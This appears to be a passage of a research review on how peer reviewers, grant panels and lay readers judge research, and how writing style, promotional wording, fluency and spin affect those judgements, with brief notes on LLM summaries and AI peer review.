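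*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two of these trials. In the earlier one, 221 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16 per cent found none. In the other, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a basic failure of soundness.

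The largest trial also involved BMJ reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about ways of organising medical care, which reviewers from any specialty could follow. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and they knew that the papers belonged to a study. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers who received no training spent an average of nearly 110 minutes on a paper, more than 20 times as long as the economists.

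Reviewers in Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, still missed most of the major errors, finding an average of 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. A funder who relies on a single reviewer therefore has a fair chance of getting one who notices almost none of the errors.

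Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors at first. On the second paper, reviewers who had worked through a training package at home found 3.14 major errors on average, those who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96, and those with no training found 2.13. Six months later, the groups no longer clearly differed.

Counting the errors that reviewers found makes them look worse than they were, because some stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. One reviewer from the earlier BMJ trial wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. That review would score three out of eight, even though it was a good one.

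The reviewers' recommendations were better than their error counts. Even without training, 76 per cent recommended rejecting the second of the three papers, but about a quarter did not, although it had nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues didn't send anyone versions without the added errors, so it is hard to know how many reviewers would have rejected those too.

The reviewers who missed the errors may have been the ones who liked the papers. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that makes the groups different from the start. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with under 40 per cent of the others. Finding the error presumably led some reviewers to recommend rejection, but reviewers who already have a good impression of a paper may also look less hard for errors.

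None of these trials varied the quality of the writing, so they can't show whether polished prose makes errors easier or harder to notice. They do show that errors can make a competent-looking paper unsound without making its prose worse, and that many experts won't notice them.

### Is it wrong to reward clarity?

Feld and colleagues don't think reviewers should ignore the writing. They doubt reviewers can, and they consider good writing part of a paper's quality because it helps other scientists, policymakers and the public understand the ideas. They would rather offer free courses and editing to researchers who struggle to write well.

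Reviewers also can't give credit for strengths they don't notice. If a student compared two carefully matched groups but mentioned the matching only on page 30, a reader with five minutes will miss it. An editor who moves it to the introduction makes that reader's judgement more accurate, so it would be odd to call the resulting change in rating a bias.

Better information probably explains some of the higher ratings, but is unlikely to explain all of them. Clearer writing should make weaknesses as well as strengths easier to see. A clear introduction can show that a study's groups were well matched, or that it had no comparison group. The average rating rose. Better information alone should have raised the ratings of good papers and lowered those of bad ones, with little change on average unless the economists had been too hard on the originals.

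The reviewers may well have been too hard on the unedited papers, and for a sensible reason. If badly written papers are usually weaker, a reader in a hurry is right to mark them down a little. Editing breaks that pattern because it gives weak papers good prose too. The experiment can't show whether reviewers were reasonably treating good writing as a sign of quality or simply liked smooth text. Feld and colleagues divided the papers by writing quality, not by soundness, so we can't tell whether the weak papers gained as much as the good ones.

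Favouring clear writing makes more sense for a journal than for a funder. A journal is choosing texts for people to read, while a funder is mostly choosing research that hasn't happened yet and can pay for an editor later. *Content and communication* (2008) argues that some of the failings of peer review may come from reviewers not separating the scientific content from the writing. A funder that asked reviewers to score the two separately could at least see when a proposal scores well only for its writing.

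Reviewers may also need help to notice what a clear text leaves out. Omissions are hard to spot because reviewers have no faulty sentence to object to. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions.

A checklist seems to help reviewers spot inadequate reporting. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested how well reviewers of 119 clinical trial reports judged nine points: whether each of eight important items was adequately reported, and whether the researchers had switched the main outcome. The journals' usual reviewers judged an average of 5.03 points correctly, compared with 4.5 expected from coin tosses. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but who had a short online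 course and a checklist, got 6.39. The usual reviewers may have noticed gaps they didn't mention, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. That matters less to a funder, who reads only what reviewers write down.

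## Do grant panels reward the way a proposal is written?

Grant panels seem to favour some kinds of wording, especially words that praise the research or give it broad appeal. It is much less clear that proposals worded this way lead to better research. Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, so no feature of a proposal can predict its score very well.

### How a panel decides

Most large funders decide in stages. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, describe how the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's largest funder of social science, did this between 2013 and 2018. Staff sent each proposal to around five academics, hoping to get three usable reviews. Applicants could nominate two academic reviewers. Reviewers commented on originality, methods, value for money and likely impact, and gave an overall grade from 1 (poor)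 to 6 (outstanding). ESRC usually rejected proposals that averaged below 4.5.

The remaining applicants could write a two-page reply to the reviewers. Two panel members then read the proposal, the reviews and the reply, and scored the proposal on a ten-point scale. Only the proposals they liked best went to the rest of the panel, which had 15 to 20 academics and a few people who might use the research. The panel ranked these proposals, and a smaller committee made the final decision.

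Most panel members therefore saw a proposal only after several other people had judged it. The writing probably has the most influence on those first readers, because a proposal that confuses them may never reach anyone else.

A proposal is also harder to judge than a finished paper. Reviewers of a paper can ask whether the results support the conclusions, but a proposal has no results yet, so its reviewers have to guess how likely the project is to succeed and how much its success would matter. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that there is no correct score to compare these guesses with. Even the eventual outcome can be a poor guide to whether the panel chose well. If a team had to abandon a well-designed vaccine because of side effects that nobody could have predicted, that wouldn't mean the panel was wrong to fund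 it.

### How much reviewers agree

Researchers can at least check whether reviewers agree with each other. Jerrim and de Vries had data on 4,144 ESRC proposals and 15,047 reviews, and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the scores that different reviewers gave the same proposal. This means that about a fifth of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between proposals that reviewers agree on. (The correlation doesn't need squaring here, because both scores contain the disagreement.)

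Newer studies give similar figures. Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers' scores for 2,267 recent UK proposals in social science, engineering and physical science. Panel members' scores correlated more strongly, at 0.38, but the members had all read the same reviews before scoring. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.18 to 0.29.

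Averaging several reviews gives a more reliable score, because the reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If a single review has a reliability of r, the average of n reviews has a reliability of n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r). With r at 0.2, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43. The Norwegian funders used between three and five reviews per proposal on average, which gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviews per proposal to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

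This limits how well the writing, or anything else about a proposal, can predict its score. Even if the quality of the writing perfectly predicted the average score from hundreds of reviewers, its correlation with the average of three reviews would be only about 0.65, the square root of 0.43. If its correlation with the average score from hundreds of reviewers were a more realistic 0.3, its correlation with the average of three would be about 0.2.

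*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of reviewer agreement, reports a more extreme result. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The reviewers did not agree at all on which applications were better, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

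But these applications were all fairly good. According to UW–Madison, where the researchers worked, NIH had funded some straight away and the others after revision. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) studied 2,076 NIH applications of all standards and found that the average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.61. When they dropped roughly the worst-rated third, the estimated reliability for the rest fell to zero. Reviewers are much better at telling weak applications from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

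Forscher, Cox and colleagues (*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, 2019) also used applications that NIH eventually funded, but had about 26 scientists read each one. They estimated that the average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

Discussion can bring the members of a grant panel into agreement without making different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes mock panels whose members barely agreed before they met, with a score of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

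In contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* reports very high agreement between reviewers in a large EU research programme. However, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell proposals apart. Of the Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because most proposals got similar scores. Scores in the EU programme were also generally high, which could explain some of the agreement.

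### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Even if reviewers agreed closely, they could still be judging badly. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion they scored. The researchers suspect this is because reviewers can easily count someone's earlier grants and publications, whether or not the count is a good guide to the new project. Reviewers might also agree about polished writing because it is easy to recognize.

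Grant panels can reward something uninformative, as ESRC's experience with nominated reviewers shows. These reviewers almost always gave high scores, and their scores were almost unrelated to those of independent reviewers. Even so, a good review from a nominated reviewer was strongly linked to getting the grant.

Jerrim and de Vries also found that a single negative review was associated with a fall in the chance of funding from around 55 per cent to around 25 per cent, even when the other reviewers liked the proposal. Sometimes that reviewer will have found a real flaw. But if one reviewer out of three can prevent a proposal from being funded, applicants have good reason to remove any passage that a hurried reader might misunderstand.

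Funders should also be careful with the tone of reviews, because a glowing review may only reflect how the reviewer usually writes. Forscher and colleagues counted words such as "outstanding" and "deficient" in written reviews. They found that a reviewer tended to use similar language about different proposals, while different reviewers used different language about the same one. They estimated that it would take at least 86 reviewers per proposal to raise the reliability of these word counts to 0.5.

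### The wording that panels favour

Promotional language means words that praise the work rather than describe it, such as "novel" or "groundbreaking". *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports that a higher percentage of such words in a proposal was associated with up to double the chance of funding. For a funder that backs 15 per cent of proposals, doubling would mean a 30 per cent chance, though most proposals would differ by less.

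Panels may have been rewarding the ideas rather than the words, since the researchers also found that more innovative proposals contained more promotional language. To study the words themselves, they changed the promotional language in their data in a computer-assisted experiment, and concluded that such language helps communicate an idea's merit. A more convincing test would give some reviewers the original proposal and others a plainer version, as Feld and colleagues did with edited economics papers.

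David Markowitz's *What Words Are Worth* (2019) looks at the size of awards instead, using almost 20,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Science Foundation. Grants with longer abstracts tended to be larger, by about $372 for each extra word, as did grants whose abstracts used fewer common words and expressed more certainty. This doesn't show that lengthening an abstract brings in more money, because a bigger project both costs more and takes longer to describe. All of these proposals won funding, so they can't show how funded proposals differ from rejected ones.

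The most useful evidence comes from the Gates Foundation, because its reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, so a famous name couldn't influence them. Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray analysed 6,794 applications to one of its programmes for a 2019 working paper, *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, and followed it with a shorter article in 2020. They distinguished narrow words, which appear mainly in proposals on particular topics, from broad words, which are common across many topics. Proposals scored higher when they used more broad words and lower when they used more narrow ones.

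Women tended to use more narrow words than men and got lower scores. Their proposal topics and earlier research records didn't explain the gap, but it was no longer statistically significant after Kolev and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the titles and descriptions. The study was observational, so the broad words may have come with ideas that reviewers preferred for other reasons. Still, it suggests that hiding applicants' names doesn't stop writing style from affecting who gets funded.

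### Whether panel scores predict results

The effect of wording on panel scores might not matter much if the scores reliably predicted good research. The main evidence that they do is a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* Li and Agha followed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 the best. With adjustments for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The panels therefore seemed to recognise something that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

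Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. Given one grant with above-average citations and one without, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

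These results are more compatible than they look. The average grant in the full data got 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which implies that scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in that data too. Li and Agha described a difference between averages, while Fang and colleagues examined how well a score can pick out individual grants. An agency that makes thousands of grants could benefit from that difference, but it would be little help to a funder choosing between two good proposals.

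Both studies also leave out the proposals that NIH rejected. Li and Agha did this on purpose, because a grant helps people publish, so funded researchers would probably have produced more than rejected ones even if the panel had chosen at random. But leaving out the rejected proposals may make panels look worse at predicting results than they are. If scores and results both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants, the correlation among the top-scoring fifth would be about 0.1, close to what Fang and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because citations are spread far more unevenly than a bell curve.

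Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top 2 per cent got significantly more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to recognise the very best proposals and the weak ones, but not to rank those in between, where most funders have to set the cutoff. Its other explanation is that well-known scientists may get both better scores and more citations because they are well known.

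Li and Agha tried to test whether panels were merely rewarding skill at writing proposals. They reasoned that people who had won NIH grants before would be better at writing proposals, so they adjusted for past grants, and the link between scores and results barely changed. This is a crude test because they didn't measure the writing itself. People also win grants by doing good research, and an experienced applicant can still write a bad proposal.

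### Reviewers who know the topic

Reviewers who work on a proposal's topic should find it easier to judge the research separately from the prose, but they may also have friends, rivals or favourite theories in the field. Two large studies had opposite results on whether such reviewers give higher or lower scores.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues describe an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them. The researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Experts may be harsher because they can see more of what could go wrong.

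Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, but were also better at judging the quality of those applicants' projects. Li concluded that the benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and may want money for their own field, which could explain why they were generous when Boudreau's reviewers were harsh.

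However, experts don't agree with each other more than other reviewers do. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time for weaker proposals but only 33 to 35 per cent for the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise made almost no difference. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialist reviewers to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more. Specialists may notice problems that informed people can reasonably disagree about, so their disagreement can be useful to a funder who asks what it is about.

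Müller thinks panels are increasingly short of such people. In small fields, the best-qualified reviewers have often worked with the applicants, so conflict-of-interest rules exclude them. Their replacements know less about the topic and, in Müller's experience, rely more on surface features such as formal quality and how closely a proposal echoes the funder's language. This is plausible, and it could help explain why broad words did well at the Gates Foundation. But none of these studies tested whether reviewers who know less about a topic are more easily swayed by the writing.

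### Whether the favoured wording goes with better research

The two studies that compared winning language with later results had different findings. In the study of promotional language, funded proposals with more praise words led to more publications and citations. At the Gates Foundation, the wording that raised reviewers' scores did not predict better research output. Women's output also rose more than men's after a grant, which would be surprising if reviewers had been right to score their proposals lower.

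Both could be correct, since promotional words aren't the same as broad words and the programmes were different. If so, favouring one kind of wording might help a funder while favouring another does nothing.

More importantly, neither study measured whether the research was sound. Herzenstein and colleagues found that positive words were associated with failed replications, but they studied finished papers rather than proposals and used a different list of words. Researchers who are confident about an exciting idea might well write more enthusiastically, get more money and attract more citations without being right more often.

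Praise is also easy to add, especially with an LLM, so its link with innovation may not last once applicants know that panels reward it.

These findings don't show that panels are wrong to reward clear explanation, because the wording studies counted words and didn't ask whether readers could follow the plan. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that reviewers would disagree less about a proposal that states its aims and explicitly connects them to the funder's criteria. They didn't test this idea, but it fits their data, in which reviewers' lasting habits accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement and the particular application accounted for much more.

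A funder could run the missing experiment on its own applications. It would need one editor to remove the praise from some proposals, another to make the methods in others easier to follow, and enough reviewers to score the original and edited versions separately. Because reviewers agree so little, the experiment would need more than a handful of proposals.

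## How well do readers outside the field judge research from the way it is told?

Readers outside a field, including most non-expert funders, can judge research a little better than chance when someone tells them plainly what the researchers did and how strong the evidence is. They do worse when they rely on how well they feel they understand the research, because an easy text can make them feel they understand it without giving them the information they need.

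### Processing fluency

People can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for a sign that the text is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true. Repeating a claim also makes people more likely to judge it true, because they take it in more easily the second time.

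Fluency also affects what readers think of a writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer ones, which made readers less willing to admit the applicants. Armstrong's management academics, by contrast, marked down very simple passages, perhaps because they expected research, unlike admissions essays, to sound academic.

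The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, describes an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency, the feeling that a claim is easy to take in, is a good guide to truth for people who come across more true claims than false ones. Someone reading a decent encyclopedia is in that position, but a funder may not be if most of the proposals it receives are unsound. Applicants also choose their words to win money.

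### Easy articles and confident readers

Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, had non-experts read about scientific claims in popular articles or in articles written for experts. According to The Psychologist, people who read a popular article agreed more with the claim it supported, felt surer that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert.

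The popular articles contained little information, so these readers had little reason to feel well equipped. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports the researchers' explanation that a simplified account can leave readers thinking they already know most of the subject. Jargon is unpleasant to read, but it reminds people that a topic is complicated.

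Funders risk checking the clearest proposals least. Suppose a foundation officer reads two proposals for detecting deception in AI systems, one clear and one dense. The officer might send the dense one to a specialist and approve the clear one without consulting one, even if both have the same flaw. A funder could avoid this by sending every proposal above a certain grant size to a specialist, however clear it seems.

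Later experiments suggest that easy-to-read texts make people rely more on their own judgement only when the texts agree with what they already believe. People seem to become more aware of their limits when a claim contradicts their beliefs, much as they do when the writing is difficult. The effect is therefore most likely to affect funders who already favour the proposed approach.

### Feeling sure and being right

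Easier writing can improve understanding as well as confidence, but the two don't always rise together. For *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (2021), Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues gave 170 third-year science students abstracts about social anxiety, solar cells or populist politics. They had written four versions of each abstract. The hardest had 230 words, including 15 acronyms and four hedges, while the easiest had 110 words and no acronyms or hedges.

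The students rated how confident they were that they had understood, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The students also answered multiple-choice questions about why the researchers had done the work and what its take-home message was.

| Version of the abstract | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 49 | 48% |
| Hard | 55 | 41% |
| Easy | 58 | 39% |
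| Easiest | 62 | 58% |

Students were more confident with each easier version, but only the easiest one improved their understanding. Those who read the "easy" version, which was not the easiest, were about 9 points more confident than those who read the hardest one, yet got slightly fewer answers right. With roughly 160 answers per version, that drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that understanding improved along with confidence.

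Ryba and colleagues report that easier writing improved understanding overall, and the trend was statistically significant. The improvement seems to come almost entirely from the easiest version. That version was much shorter than the others, used the first person, and had no hedges, so it is hard to say what helped. A student can pick out the main message more easily when nothing qualifies it, but if the hedges were warranted, the student learns an overstated version of the result.

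The questions also tested only whether students knew what the researchers were claiming. A funder also needs to know whether the evidence supports those claims, and this experiment can't show whether easier writing helps with that.

### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that one has understood something, whereas explanatory clarity is a property of a text. A reader can have this feeling after reading a text that explains very little.

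People can't investigate everything, so they need some way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they often rely on their feelings, and keep going while they feel confused but stop once things seem clear. On this view, the habit works well enough in ordinary life, but if someone creates a false sense of clarity, people may stop before they reach the flaws. Someone who doesn't care about the truth also has an advantage, since they can adjust their story until it feels as clear as possible, while an honest researcher has to leave in the awkward parts.

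One of Nguyen's examples is conspiracy theories, which make almost any event easy to explain. The other is institutional metrics. At a university where Nguyen once worked, departments entered students' test scores into a database that linked each class to the department's learning outcomes, and those outcomes to the university's core values. A lecturer could easily show how a multiple-choice test supported the university's mission. This didn't establish whether the students had learned to think better, and the neatness of the system made people less likely to ask. A funder's scoring grid could have the same effect if staff stop asking what a score of 4 for "rigour" is based on.

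The argument assumes that people can feel more clarity without understanding more, and that they stop inquiring when they feel it. The students' results support the first claim, since the middle versions of the abstracts raised their confidence but not their number of correct answers. The easiest version raised both, so a feeling of clarity is sometimes justified. The experiment doesn't test the second claim, because the students had only a short abstract and couldn't look anything up.

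Scharrer and colleagues come closer to testing Nguyen's idea, because their readers felt less need of an expert after reading an easy article. But the readers were only reporting what they wanted, and some might have consulted an expert anyway. Nguyen accepts that the argument makes the idea plausible and that it needs more empirical work.

Nguyen also thinks people are easier to fool in some subjects than others. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, bridges fall down and everyone notices. Claims about morality, or about scientific questions that laypeople can't check, have no such obvious test. Many claims in AI alignment research don't have one either.

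Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, and investigating them more. It is fairer for funders to test their own sense of having understood than to distrust clear writing, which would penalise researchers for explaining themselves well. After reading a proposal, a funder could put it away and try to write down how the team would get from its experiment to its conclusion. If they can't, the proposal was probably less clear than it felt.

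### Sounding scientific

A scientific style can also mislead readers. When researchers gave 1,467 lay readers short research summaries, a more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Making the text easier to read had no effect on either judgment.

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on this question. People rated explanations of psychological findings, such as the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

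Everyone rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But people without training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, and mentioning it helped the bad explanations most. Students taking a neuroscience course made the same mistake, while experts did not. So a funder who knows a little about a field may still be misled in the same way.

Other researchers have found the same effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found it in university students, and adding pictures of brains made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that people generally prefer explanations that mention a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even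 when the added information is irrelevant.

Irrelevant mathematics can make research look better to readers outside technical fields. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, added an irrelevant sentence containing an equation to a research abstract and showed it to people with postgraduate degrees. Those from the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the research higher with the equation, while those from mathematics, science and technology did not. Many alignment proposals contain equations, and a funder without mathematical training can't tell which ones matter to the argument.

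### Exaggeration in science news

People outside a field often learn about its research secondhand. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Forty per cent of the press releases contained more direct advice than the paper did, and 33 per cent contained a stronger claim about cause and effect.

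When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the related news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. Copying is a likely explanation, because journalists often write from press releases. The comparison can't prove this, since an exciting topic might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. A funder who reads an applicant's press releases or annual report is relying on the same kind of text, so can't assume that the university has kept its claims modest.

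Exaggerating a treatment's benefits changes what readers believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), 900 patients and carers read a news story about a drug, either with spin or rewritten without it. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify. Readers estimated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. Spin raised the average by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory research, 1.8 for early trials and 2.3 for large randomised trials.

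These effects are roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, several times the 0.2 by which professional editing raised economists' ratings of papers. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different readers and questions. The readers' judgments were understandable, since someone who has only a news story can't know which limitations it left out.

AI summaries can introduce a similar error. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. The models often turned a result about the people in a study into a general claim. For example, "the treatment improved sleep in these patients" might become "the treatment improves sleep". The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in human-written ones. Most of the models overgeneralised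 even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

The models in this test are now well behind the best available, so today's error rate could be quite different. But the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so it is risky to assume the problem has gone away. A funder without technical knowledge can check an AI summary for it by finding the main claim in the original and comparing how many conditions are attached to that claim in the original and in the summary.

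### What science journalists notice

Science journalists are outsiders too, but they judge research for a living. Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?*, asked 181 of them to rate short descriptions of invented psychology studies. The researchers randomly varied the number of participants, whether the participants were a convenience sample or more representative of the US population, the p-value, and the prestige of the university. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so a lower one is stronger evidence.)

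Only sample size clearly affected the ratings. In an earlier version of the study, Godoy Bottesini (2022), *Research Practices in Psychology and How We Communicate About Them*, studies with 500 to 1,000 participants scored 0.73 points higher for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale than studies with 50 to 89, and 0.59 points higher for newsworthiness. A much lower p-value raised trust by only 0.15 points, and a more representative sample raised it by 0.12. Whether the research came from a prestigious university made no difference.

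The journalists were right to care about sample size, although a large sample won't fix a biased comparison. Having ten times as many participants reduces the margin of error to about a third, and sample size also helped statistical models predict which psychology findings would replicate.

The journalists probably should have paid more attention to the p-values. Their written answers suggest that most of them asked only whether a result was statistically significant. But a p-value of 0.04 is only just significant, and researchers can reach it fairly easily by trying several analyses. A p-value of 0.001 is harder to get by luck.

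When Godoy Bottesini asked the readers afterwards, they agreed that a representative sample makes a study more valid about as strongly as they agreed that a large sample does. Yet whether a sample was representative had barely affected their ratings. Funders may likewise believe they are weighing something that hardly influences their decisions, and they could find out by comparing their past scores with the features of the proposals.

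The journalists also trusted experiments about half a point more than correlational studies. Nobody had assigned the designs at random, so differences in topic might explain some of the gap. But an experiment is usually better evidence of cause and effect, and a layperson can often recognise one from a short description.

Other journalists may do worse. The Journalist's Resource notes that the participants came from the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, one of the researchers, who has written a lot about psychology's replication problems. They may therefore have known more than most journalists about small samples. More than half of the participants guessed afterwards that the researchers had been varying sample size, so some may have given the answers they thought a good journalist should give. The same wish could have led them to ignore university prestige.

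Results with real studies are similar. *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 413 journalists, journalism academics and graduate students read summaries of published psychology studies and rated how much they would like to report on them. The researchers suspected that striking results would attract journalists to weaker studies, so they hid the results from half of the participants. With or without the results, participants were more interested in studies whose findings had replicated, although nobody told them which ones had. They also preferred studies whose researchers had published their plans in advance.

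The replication test used only 21 findings. Replicable studies can also differ from others in many ways, such as having a more sensible topic, so the test can't show what the journalists were responding to. It does suggest that non-specialists who know a little about research can have useful instincts about it.

Many of the journalists in the earlier experiment said they would normally ask an outside expert before trusting a finding. The easiness effect makes people less inclined to ask, so a professional habit of calling an expert, however clear the study seems, may protect journalists better than any skill at reading.

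### Laypeople as forecasters

Ordinary readers can also predict replication to some extent. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a PhD in psychology short descriptions of 27 well-known studies and asked them whether each had replicated. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59 per cent of the time. Since 14 of the 27 had replicated, answering yes every time would have scored 52 per cent.

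Another group also saw how strong the original evidence was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, they were given a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis with how well they fit the absence of an effect. They also saw a short label interpreting the number, such as "moderate evidence". This group was right 67 per cent of the time, so one line about the evidence added about eight correct answers in every hundred.

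Agreement among the readers was also informative. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, most of them expected ten of the studies to replicate, and nine did. Most expected four others to fail, and all four did. They were divided on the remaining 13, of which five replicated. The researchers drew these groups after seeing the ratings, and the pattern could be partly luck because there were so few studies. A funder with several non-expert staff could still learn something from whether they all find a claim implausible, if they write down their answers before discussing it.

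Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, found that laypeople who read the papers' own words could not predict which studies would replicate. They recruited 405 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about 50 of them read each of 89 psychology studies. The readers saw the original abstract and a description of one experiment, without its results. They were paying attention, since 92 per cent of their answers about the number of participants were correct. For every one of the 89 studies, their average prediction was that it would replicate, but only 36 did.

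Their ratings of how well they understood each abstract are the most relevant part for a funder:

| How clear the main findings seemed | Answers | Average predicted chance of replication | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea | 439 | 61% | 52% |
| A rough guess | 1,053 | 65% | 44% |
| A general idea | 1,806 | 70% | 41% |
| Very clear | 1,160 | 74% | 32% |

Readers trusted studies more when they understood them better, but the studies they understood better replicated less often. The second pattern is less certain than it looks in the table, which counts each study about 50 times. Across the 89 studies, average clarity had a correlation of −0.18 with replication, which could be chance, and 0.51 with the readers' own predictions, which is too strong to be chance.

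The link between clear abstracts and failed replications may reflect differences between fields, so it does not show that clear abstracts are a bad sign. In the project that produced these replications, findings from social psychology held up about half as often as findings from cognitive psychology, and laypeople probably find experiments about relationships easier to follow than experiments about memory. A funder comparing proposals within one field might not see the link at all. Still, this is one of the few direct tests of whether research that seems clear to outsiders is sounder, and the results give no reason to think so.

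Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the material. Researchers who predicted the outcomes for the set that Wang and colleagues used were right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 67 and 86 per cent for the two projects that supplied the other 27 studies. The readers also differed. Most of those in the more successful experiment were first-year psychology students.

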